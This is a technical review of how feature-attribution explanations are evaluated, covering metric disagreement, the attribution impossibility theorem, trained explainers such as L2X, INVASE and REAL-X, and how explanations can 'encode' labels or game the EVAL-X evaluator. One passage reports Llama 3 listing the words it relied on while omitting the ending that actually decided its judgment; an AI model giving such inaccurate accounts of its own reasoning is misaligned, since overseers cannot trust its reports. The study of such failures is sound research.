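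Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, attribute each reasoning step to earlier ones. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one earlier step or part of the question at a time and records the change in log-probability. To test the attributions, they delete up to 20% of the earlier text units, starting with those ranked most important, and measure the area under the curve of log-probability drops.

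AttriCoT scored 231 on school maths problems solved by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Thought Anchors, which masks sentences and measures the change in the whole token distribution, scored 196. Having the model rank the steps scored 89, or 107 with a worked example in the prompt. AttriCoT scored highest in nearly all combinations of four models and five data sets. Its lead over Thought Anchors is partly due to the test, which deletes text and records log-probabilities just as AttriCoT does. The low scores for self-ranking suggest that asking a model which steps mattered is a poor substitute for testing them.

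For agents that use tools over many steps, *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) annotates the component mainly responsible for an action and, where relevant, the chain of events leading to it. Its baseline methods performed very differently on short-range and long-range causes. As with boxes drawn around objects in photos, the annotated cause isn't necessarily what the model used.

### Classifier results that do not carry over

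Kernel SHAP did best overall in the regression experiments of Hama and colleagues, but it was weaker at attributing generated text to sentences in the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared its weighting of altered contexts with ContextCite's equal weighting. Equal weighting found more influential sentences, especially with few altered contexts.

Attention's poor comprehensiveness scores in ERASER don't generalise either. On Llama-3.1-70B, Huang and Chan found that attention had the best average π-Soft-NS of any method, 0.619. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so it has to be tested on each model.

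A sentence in the prompt can also get a low score because the model already learned the same fact in training. Deleting the sentence may then leave the answer unchanged, which gives the sentence a score near zero even though it supports the answer. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on some of the passages they later used as context. The rankings from before and after fine-tuning overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical. No method could reliably distinguish learned passages from new ones; the best was correct 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

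Fine-tuning produces a different model, so the change in rankings that Trinh and colleagues treat as a failure may be correct. If the new model's answer no longer depends on a passage, that passage should get a low score. The score is misleading only if a reader takes it to mean that the passage doesn't support the answer.

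## Why do the metrics disagree, and which can be trusted?

People who use attribution methods at work often get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable, so they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

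Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these answers. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the share of the top $k$ features that two attributions have in common. *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it holds the same place in both lists. The other measures compare signs, or the order of features that the user cares about. The researchers then compared six attribution methods on several kinds of data:

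- On COMPAS, a data set about defendants' risk of reoffending, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants.
- On a news classifier, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.
- On photos, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored whole image segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

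Feature agreement looked somewhat better on COMPAS, but the data set has only seven features and the researchers compared the top five, so two random selections would share 71% of their features on average.

Conflicting attributions can all be correct. On tabular data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Koenen and Wright explain most such conflicts by differences in what the methods measure, such as sensitivity or contribution, and in the reference values they use. When they correlated each feature's scores across COMPAS defendants, instead of ranking the features for one defendant, the methods that don't rely on plain gradients agreed closely. This makes sense because, in a linear model, changing the reference value shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount. That doesn't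 affect the correlation across defendants, but it can change which feature ranks first for one of them.

Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting attributions. In 86% of the answers, participants either relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know what to do. The paper calls for better metrics to settle these conflicts, but this can work only if the metrics agree with one another.

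### Do the metrics give consistent results?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrowed its tests from psychology. Psychologists can't observe intelligence directly, but they can check whether different raters and questionnaires give consistent results. A measure that fails such checks can't be valid, although one that passes may still measure the wrong thing.

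One experiment applied four attribution methods to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using all 10,000 test images. The methods were gradient size, gradient times input, DeepSHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to layer-wise relevance propagation. The experiment evaluated the attributions with the faithfulness estimate, which removes one pixel at a time, and with AOPC, the average drop in the score as pixels are removed in order of importance. For AOPC, up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels were removed, starting with either the most or the least important.

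Each metric ranks the four methods on every image. The table shows how well each metric's rankings agree from image to image, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement). The AOPC values are for 100 removed pixels.

| Metric | Filling with the mean colour | Filling with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
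| AOPC, least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Researchers often regard an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and every value in the table is far below that.

The average result can be reliable even when alpha is low. Suppose one method beats another on 55% of the images. With 10,000 images, a lead that large would almost never arise by chance, so the first method is better on average for this model and metric. But for any single image, it has only a 55% chance of being the better choice. Some of the variation between images may be real, since a method can suit some images better than others.

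The metrics also disagreed about which attribution method was best on average. When pixels were replaced with the mean colour, gradient times input ranked first if the most important pixels were replaced first, but last if the least important were replaced first. For a given attribution method, the faithfulness estimate and the first version of AOPC had a correlation of 0.00 to 0.34 across images. Even scores from the same version of AOPC had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77 when the pixels were filled differently.

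Some of the study's correlations are easy to misread. A high AOPC is good when the most important pixels are removed first and bad when the least important are removed first. The correlation of 0.77 between the two versions for DeepSHAP therefore means that it tended to do well by one version on images where it did badly by the other. A likely reason is that the model's score for some photos drops easily whichever pixels are removed. Tomsett and colleagues also cite slightly negative correlations between the faithfulness estimate and the least-important-first version of AOPC as a sign of inconsistency, although by their own definitions these indicate weak agreement.

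They stress that one network and one data set can show only that these metrics *can* be unreliable. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to 14 metrics, eight data sets and many more attribution methods. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues also found that the metrics seem to measure different properties, and that results on one data set may not hold on another. For example, DeepSHAP did not always beat DeepLIFT, which has weaker theoretical support but needs less computation.

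The 14 metrics disagree partly because they test different parts of the attribution. Six test only the features with the highest scores, three test only those with the lowest, and five test the whole attribution. A method can easily get one end of the ranking right and the other wrong. Agreement between metrics can also be misleading, because 11 of the 14 mask parts of the image and may share a bias.

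### Can a metric recognise a bad attribution?

One way to test a metric is to give it an attribution that is bad by design. Tomsett and colleagues included an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a photo and uses no information about the model. It consistently ranked last on the faithfulness estimate, but it and deep Taylor decomposition had the best AOPC scores when the least important pixels were perturbed first.

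The photos partly explain this failure. An edge detector gives its lowest scores to large areas of a single colour, such as the sky, and painting these over with the mean colour removes little that the network needs.

The network's high confidence also put some of the other methods at a disadvantage. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP give negative scores to evidence against the predicted class, so the test removes that evidence first. This should raise the predicted class's probability, but on 59% of the images that probability was already above 0.99 and could barely rise. Both methods did worse than random removal overall, but better on the 1,600 images where confidence was at most 0.8. Using logits, which have no upper limit, might have avoided this part of the problem.

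Chan and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a general test. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the test compares metrics by how often each one rates faithful explanations above random ones. The uncorrected soft-perturbation metric for language models would do badly on such a test, since it ranked random scores second of eight. Passing is only a minimum requirement, as with F-Fidelity's noise test.

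Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded in a 2025 study, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Azzolin and colleagues, also in 2025, questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for some graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules or social networks.

### Is the disagreement just measurement error?

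If all the metrics are imperfect measures of the same quantity, they should agree more as measurement improves. Some evidence supports this view. Sensitivity-n compares predicted and actual drops in the model's output when random sets of pixels are removed. Gevaert and colleagues changed it to remove whole image segments, which gave clearer differences relative to the noise on large images. In the ROAD experiments, better filling of removed pixels also brought the results from the two orders of removal much closer together.

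But some conflicts remain even without error. In the earlier model $3ab + 2cd$, deletion and insertion favour different rankings, although we can compute every score exactly and the altered inputs could all be ordinary. More data or better filling would not remove the conflict.

Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue that the metrics test different claims. An attribution is a list of numbers that can be read in more than one way. For the three-feature model $4x_1 + 2x_2x_3$, the Shapley attribution (4, 1, 1) is right as a claim that $x_1$ matters most, but wrong as a prediction of the effect of removing $x_2$ alone. Whether it is faithful depends on which reading is chosen.

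### Three choices behind every metric

To make these choices visible, Shanklin and colleagues write each metric in the same form:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\,\ell(\omega; s)\,\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation and $s$ is the model's score. The formula has three components:

- The *comparisons*, $\nu$, are the altered inputs on which the test runs the model, and how often it uses each one.
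- The *assessment*, $\ell$, records how well the model's response to an altered input fits the explanation.
- The *aggregation*, $\mathcal{A}$, combines all the assessments into one number, usually by averaging.

The paper rewrites eight existing metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table describes six of them.

| Metric | Comparisons | What counts as a good response | Aggregation |
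|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Selected features removed | The score falls | One comparison |
| AOPC | Growing sets of top features removed | The score falls | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected features kept | The score stays high | One comparison |
| PGU | Noise added to the features outside the top set | The score hardly changes | Average |
| Infidelity | Random changes from a chosen distribution | The score changes by the predicted amount | Average |
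| Faithfulness correlation | Random feature sets of one size removed | The score falls more when the attribution predicts a larger fall | Correlation |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC measure responses in the same way and differ only in the comparisons they make. Sufficiency tests something different about the model, so a low correlation between sufficiency and comprehensiveness is not evidence that either metric is faulty.

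Two metrics are rank-non-equivalent if, for even one model score and input, they rank two explanations in strictly opposite orders. To prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness all conflict with one another, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features, all equal to 1, a score of 20 and a reference value of 0.

- Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 points, for features 1 to 4 respectively.
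- Keeping only features 1 and 2 leaves a score of 1. Keeping only 2 and 3 leaves 7, only 3 and 4 leaves 6, and only 1 and 4 leaves 5.

Infidelity here uses single-feature removals, and the other two metrics use the top two features.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
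| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores better on one metric. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features contribute almost nothing without the others. Nothing in the example is random or approximate, so measurement error can't explain the disagreement.

The proof shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how common they are. Shanklin and colleagues chose the model and the attributions by hand, and standard methods are unlikely to produce (2, 4, 3, 1) for this model. Measuring how often conflicts occur requires experiments such as those of Tomsett and colleagues, where conflicts come from noise and unfamiliar inputs as well as real differences between claims.

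Their conclusion that all these metrics share one idea of faithfulness also depends partly on their framework, which includes only tests that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs. Someone who defines faithfulness as matching the network's internal computation would reject all eight metrics. They accept that other definitions are possible and limit their conclusion to the kinds of metric they cover.

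### How a use can narrow the choice

If metrics test different claims, the purpose of the explanation should help to decide between them. Shanklin and colleagues apply this idea to US credit-denial notices. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values relative to an approved applicant for these notices. The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender scored, but it doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them.

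The purpose of a rejection notice gives some guidance on the reference value. The notice explains why the lender rejected an application instead of approving it and should help applicants see where they fell short, so Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference applicant who only just qualifies. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published example uses a much stronger applicant, with a favourable value at the 75th percentile for every factor.

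The legal argument for this choice is weaker than the practical one. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, one example in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. But the other example uses the average of all applicants, so the rules permit that reference too.

The setting doesn't determine how to treat interactions between features. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently of everything else.

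| Factor | Shapley value | Drop if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, correcting that would help more than fixing either listed factor, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check for the error.

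Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite weakness. If either a short history or high credit use is enough to trigger the full 4 points, correcting only one changes nothing, so both would get 0 and disappear from the notice. The case rules out some evaluations but doesn't identify a single correct one. A lender has to decide whether the notice should divide responsibility or point to useful corrections before an auditor can choose a metric.

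### What the impossibility theorem covers

Other researchers have asked which conclusions an attribution can support at all. The best-known result, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, concerns methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which may be one reference input or the average over a whole data set.
- *Linearity*: if the model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own effect were the whole model.

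Integrated Gradients has both properties under mild conditions. So does the usual version of SHAP, which fills in missing features from background data without regard to the features that are present.

The theorem considers a user who wants to know how the model's score behaves as one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value, while the others stay fixed. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as "rises" and "falls", and must choose between them using only the attribution for this input. *Specificity* is the probability of correctly keeping the first candidate when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of correctly switching to the second when that is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the candidate. Then, for every complete and linear method and every rule for making the choice,

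$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss, which gives ½ for both, already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains models that follow either candidate within that range and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Large ReLU networks satisfy the second assumption when the candidates are also piecewise linear.

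Two models with a single feature show why the result holds. The feature's value is 1, the reference value is 0, and the scores are linear between the points in the table.

| Feature value | 0 (reference) | 0.8 | 1 (input) | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of model A | 6 | 5.8 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Score of model B | 6 | 6.2 | 6 | 5.8 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at $6 - 6 = 0$ for both models. But increasing the feature slightly raises A's score and lowers B's, so nobody can tell from the attribution which way the score will move. In a model that adds up separate effects, the same construction works for any feature because of linearity.

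The paper also finds frequent errors outside this worst case, in a very simple family of models, $ax^n - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. For $n = 2$ and a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.75, the attribution at $x = 1$ is $a/4 - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. With $a = 1$, the attribution is −0.75 although the slope is 1. The two have opposite signs whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and 4, about 31% of the time.

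The researchers then trained ten networks on each of eight real data sets. They tested whether each method's attributions could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature, within 10% of the feature's range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. Both tests concerned small changes, which suits methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input.

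### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits the conclusions that users can draw from attribution scores. It doesn't address disagreement between methods, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of its requirements. The theorem is often overstated. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

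It also doesn't cover gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, which are not both complete and linear. The paper proves that the gradient can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too. The question remains open for the version of SHAP that fills in missing features based on the ones present, although the researchers expect a similar result.

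Complete attributions can still be informative under the theorem. In the one-feature example, a score of 0 correctly shows that moving the feature to its reference value would leave the output unchanged. Users may also have other information, such as how the developers trained the model, or they can run the model on the changes they care about. For a question about ten pixels, the paper estimates that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

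*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. The proof relies on the *Rashomon property*, which means that equally good models can use different features. The result matters when one ranking has to cover all of those models, but a comparison of attribution methods on a fixed model involves only one.

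### What a good score can support

The one-feature example also shows how a perfect score on a metric can mislead. If the metric removes the feature, neither model's output changes, as the attribution of 0 predicts. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values therefore have zero infidelity on this test, and they also pass a completeness test. Neither result helps an applicant decide whether to raise or lower the feature.

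A metric that makes small changes would expose the problem. Raising the feature by 0.1 changes the score by +0.1 in model A and −0.1 in model B, but an attribution of 0, if read as a prediction about small changes, implies no change in either. The test also shows the direction of the effect, which is missing from the attribution, but that information comes from running the model again.

So a good score is evidence about the kind of change the metric tests, and a user who needs to know about another kind needs another metric. The theorem guarantees failure only for some models in a rich class, so Integrated Gradients may still do well on such a test for a particular model. If the method passes on the model in use, with changes like those the user has in mind, that result is better evidence than its mathematical properties or a high average over unrelated metrics.

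## How does training an explainer change what is being tested?

Many per-input methods are slow because they run the model on many altered copies of every input. A *trained explainer* does most of this work in advance by training a neural network, the *selector*, on many examples to learn which features matter. The selector then needs only one pass for each new input.

A prediction model receives the input with only the selected features visible, and training rewards the selector when the prediction is good. What the explanation describes depends on which prediction model is used.

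### Three ways to train a selector

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the goal of training a selector and a predictor together as

$$\max_{\beta,\,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{v \sim q_\beta(v \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x_v) - \lambda\, |v|\big]$$

Here $v$ is the set of selected features, $x_v$ the input with all other features masked, and $y$ the correct answer. The selector $q$ has parameters $\beta$, and the predictor $p$ has parameters $\theta$. The first term rewards predicting the answer from the visible features, and the second charges a price $\lambda$ for each of them. There are three common arrangements:

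- **Frozen model.** The original model is the predictor. Its parameters $\theta$ stay fixed, and training changes only the selector.
- **Joint predictor.** A new predictor learns together with the selector, as in L2X and INVASE. INVASE charges for each feature as in the formula, while L2X selects a set number of features for every input.
- **Separately trained predictor.** REAL-X trains a new predictor on inputs in which a coin flip decides whether each feature is visible. The selector then learns from this predictor but has no influence on it.

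The answers $y$ can come from the data or from the original model, and this choice also affects what the explanation describes. The table follows the distinctions in *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023).

| Predictor | Explains, if $y$ is the original model's output | Explains, if $y$ is the label in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen original model | The original model, including its reactions to masked inputs | The selector and the frozen model as one combined system |
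| Joint predictor | A substitute that imitates the original model | The data, through a new model |
| Separately trained predictor | A substitute that imitates the original model on partial inputs | The data |

*Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced L2X as a way to explain a given model's response. But Jethani and colleagues' experiments use L2X trained on the labels in the data, so their results don't concern any previously trained model.

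A substitute can match the original model's outputs but compute them differently. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always both 0 or both 1, a substitute that computes $4x_1 + 2x_2$ gives the same outputs as an original model that computes $4x_1 + 2x_2x_3$. The selector can then leave out $x_3$, although the original model uses it.

### How one pixel can identify a digit

A joint predictor also allows a more serious failure. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on handwritten digits and let it select one pixel per image. Its joint predictor recognised 96.0% of the digits from that pixel, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw whole images.

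They then tested the selections with EVAL-X, an independent model trained on the true labels with randomly masked inputs. EVAL-X therefore learns to predict the label from whichever values are visible, without using the selector's choices in training.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

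With ten digits, 11.4% accuracy is close to guessing, so almost all the information about the digit came from the pixel's position rather than its value. The selector sees the whole image, so it can recognise the digit itself and pick a different pixel for each answer, which is called *encoding*. The joint predictor then only has to learn which position stands for which digit.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example in which two independent features are each 0 or 1 and the label is their sum.

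| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $x_1 = 1$ | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | $x_2 = 1$ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | $x_2 = 0$ | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

One of the numbers is not normally enough to determine the sum. Here, a predictor that has learned the table is always right, even though it sees only three of the eight values.

The training objective favours such codes because they need few features. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best joint solution never selects more than one feature and can select none for one of the classes. When the label is uncertain, the code can also convey probabilities, since $d$ features allow $2^d$ different selections.

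The EVAL-X figures have three limitations. Random masks leave about half of the 784 pixels visible and practically never just one, so EVAL-X had almost no training on one-pixel images. INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, and a selection that never changes can't carry a code, so some of its fall to 50.3% may instead reflect how poorly EVAL-X predicts from those masks. REAL-X also has an advantage because its predictor is trained the same way as EVAL-X.

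For L2X, though, encoding is the only credible explanation, because one pixel can't contain enough information to distinguish ten digits with 96% accuracy. L2X's accuracy also fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X on chest X-rays labelled as showing a normal or an enlarged heart. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 of these X-rays. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and L2X's was 3.57. These rankings are evidence of plausibility, since the radiologists judged whether the visible regions were enough for a diagnosis.

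### Why features that decide what matters go missing

Encoding can also hide a single important feature while the rest of the explanation looks sensible. A common benchmark has eleven independent features. If $x_{11}$ is negative, the label depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$, and otherwise it depends on $x_3$ to $x_6$. A good explanation should always include $x_{11}$ because its sign determines which other features matter.

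Including $x_{11}$ does not help a joint method. The selector uses $x_{11}$ to choose whether to pass the predictor $x_1$ and $x_2$ or the other four features. If the predictor receives $x_1$ and $x_2$, it can already infer that $x_{11}$ is negative, so adding $x_{11}$ would increase the selection penalty without improving the prediction.

Jethani and colleagues describe how this could matter in medicine. For a patient with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting the risk of death. An explanation that showed only the scan would leave out the troponin result, which is the reason the scan mattered.

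The table gives their results on the benchmark. AUROC measures how well predictions separate the two classes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Method | Inputs where it selected $x_{11}$ | AUROC, own predictor | AUROC, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 24.3% | 0.752 | 0.742 |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 0.803 | 0.740 |
| REAL-X | 100% | 0.782 | 0.774 |

INVASE beats REAL-X when each method uses its own predictor but loses when both use EVAL-X. However, on average, 10.7% of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

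Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) proved in *Hide&Seek* that the problem can extend to any feature that matters only through the range its value falls in, such as a temperature above or below 20°C. Joint methods usually replace hidden features with 0, and the predictor can learn to treat that 0 as "warm". The selector then needs to show the temperature only on cold days.

They prove that some solution of this kind always scores better than the intended one on the training objective, and that it can omit the feature for as large a share of inputs as fall in that feature's most common range, which is half in the benchmark. In their experiments, INVASE selected $x_{11}$ for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%, while REAL-X always selected it. Omissions of $x_{11}$ accounted for nearly all of the relevant features that INVASE missed. If INVASE had always selected it, INVASE would have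 found at least 99.8% of the relevant features on all three versions of the benchmark, instead of 83% to 90%.

Their own method, Hide&Seek, keeps the joint predictor but replaces hidden features with random values drawn from the data, so no fixed value can serve as a code. Its median rate of selecting $x_{11}$ was 100%, and it took 5 seconds, compared with 76 for REAL-X and well over an hour for INVASE. Even when all features were strongly correlated, it selected $x_{11}$ more than 99% of the time.

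Ellinson and colleagues also argue that drawing the random values to fit the visible ones makes encoding impossible, because the altered inputs then have the same distribution as real inputs. They treat the selection as fixed, but the selector chooses it after seeing the input.

Suppose $a$ and $c$ are independent coin flips and the label equals $c$. The selector shows $a$ when it equals $c$, and otherwise shows nothing. After random replacement, $a$ still looks like a fair coin flip, but it matches the label 75% of the time, although the real $a$ is independent of the label. The experiments are good evidence that Hide&Seek avoids the code based on 0, but they don't rule out this code.

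### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cover all these cases with one definition. Let $E_v = 1$ mean that the method selected exactly the features in $v$. An explanation encodes if, for some selections that occur in practice, the label still depends on $E_v$ once the values of the selected features are known. In those cases,

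$$p(y \mid x_v,\, E_v = 1) \ne p(y \mid x_v)$$

In their main example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent coin flips. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 when $c = 1$, and $b$ with probability 0.9 when $c = 0$. An explanation shows only $a$ when $c = 1$ and only $b$ when $c = 0$.

Suppose it shows $a = 1$. Someone who knew only this value would reason that the label follows $a$ half the time and is otherwise a coin flip as far as $a$ is concerned. The probability that the label is 1 is then

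$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

Someone who also knew how the explanation works would infer that $c = 1$, even though the explanation never shows $c$, and would therefore raise the probability to 0.9.

A selection may depend on hidden features without encoding anything. For example, if a method chose between $a$ and $b$ based on random noise, the choice would give no information about the label.

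Oosterhuis and colleagues set a stricter standard. They require the probability of a selection to depend only on the values it shows, so the selection cannot reveal anything about the hidden features either. The choice based on noise would fail this test if the noise were one of the input features.

Neither definition involves training, so both apply to any method that returns a selection. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge short film reviews and to list every word it had relied on. Each review described the writer's day with one adjective and the film with another, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. For more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the ending, which determined which adjective applied.

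### Which evaluations can detect encoding?

ROAR, which removes the selected features and retrains, can give an encoding explanation the best possible score. In the coin-flip example, removing $a$ when $c = 1$ leaves $b$ and $c$, which carry no information about the label. A retrained model can only guess, which is a perfect result under ROAR. Puli and colleagues prove that FRESH has the same weakness in the form they analyse, which deletes the selected features instead of masking them.

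EVAL-X does better because it uses only what the visible values say about the label. Its score here is the average log-probability of the correct label, so higher is better and 0 is perfect. With an exact evaluator, the coin-flip example gives these scores:

| What the explanation shows | Encodes? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| $c$, and whichever of $a$ and $b$ it points to | No | −0.33 |
| Only whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters | Yes | −0.44 |
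| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score doesn't encode. There is no such guarantee for lower scores. If explanations may show only one feature, the encoding one scores best. Such limits are common because people want short explanations.

Their own metric, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

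$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v)\big]$$

The *mutual information* $I$ measures how much the choice of features reveals about the label beyond what their values reveal. Its average is zero only for explanations that don't encode. If $\alpha$ is large enough, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one.

The images used to test the metrics had four patches. A colour on the left determined which of two animal photos on the right set the label, "dog" or "not dog". For ROAR, the table shows the retrained model's prediction error. Higher values are better in all three columns.

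| What the explanation shows | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that counts | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that counts (encodes) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The one patch that most suggests the label (encodes) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position signals the label (encodes) | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

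ROAR can't distinguish the best explanation from two encoding explanations, and EVAL-X ranks those two above an explanation that always shows the bottom animal. Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding explanations last.

With two equally common labels, guessing scores −0.69, so any score below that is a warning of encoding. The Llama 3 explanations scored −2.78.

STRIPE-X depends on trained models, and $\alpha$ (20 in these experiments) magnifies their errors. The first explanation in the table doesn't encode, because the visible colour already determines which animal it shows. Its score should therefore have stayed at −0.34, so the drop to −0.38 must come from estimation error.

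The ranking is also so severe that, in the coin-flip example, always showing $c$, which is useless by itself for predicting the label, would rank above showing whichever of $a$ and $b$ matters. STRIPE-X is therefore more convincing as a test for encoding than as a general measure of how useful an explanation is.

### High EVAL-X scores without looking inside the model

Hsia and colleagues tested whether EVAL-X could be gamed in practice. They used a BERT classifier that labelled film reviews with 92.5% accuracy, and built explanations from its predicted labels with no other information about how it worked. They counted an explanation as detected if accuracy under EVAL-X was more than 10% lower.

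For a review the classifier had labelled positive, one scheme used word frequencies to select the words most typical of positive reviews in the training data.

| Words selected | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

With ten or more words, EVAL-X did not detect the scheme. Its score was justified in one sense, because words such as "wonderful" are evidence of a positive review. But the scheme would have picked the same words for any classifier that gave the same label. A high EVAL-X score can therefore show that the selected words predict the label, but not that a particular model used them.

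The other scheme searched for words that produced the desired answer from the evaluator. With access to EVAL-X, one word is enough to match the classifier's accuracy exactly, provided the review contains a word that triggers the right label. To select words without access to EVAL-X, Hsia and colleagues trained four evaluators of their own and took a majority vote among them. One word chosen this way gave 84.0% accuracy under EVAL-X, compared with 61.5% from word frequencies.

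This is consistent with the proof that the best EVAL-X score rules out encoding, because the proof assumes an exact evaluator. Puli and colleagues describe how an inexact evaluator can fail. For example, it might wrongly output 1 whenever its only input is one particular noise feature, and 0 whenever its only input is another. A selector with access to the label can then pick whichever noise feature produces the right output, and get a perfect score without selecting anything relevant.

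### What freezing the predictor prevents

A frozen predictor can't learn to infer the label from which features a selector shows it. If the selector shows the top-left pixel for every 7, a predictor trained jointly with it will gradually learn that this pixel means 7, while a frozen one will keep reacting to the pixel as it did before. REAL-X has similar protection because it randomly chooses which features its predictor sees during training, so the choice carries no information about the label.

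But the selector can still search for masks that happen to produce the right answer, as the word search did with EVAL-X. The original model may be especially vulnerable to this, since ordinary training doesn't include masked inputs. REAL-X may have the same problem. Its accuracy on digits fell from 93.8% with its own predictor to 86.7% under EVAL-X, although both models had the same kind of training. Some of its selections probably worked only because of quirks in its predictor.

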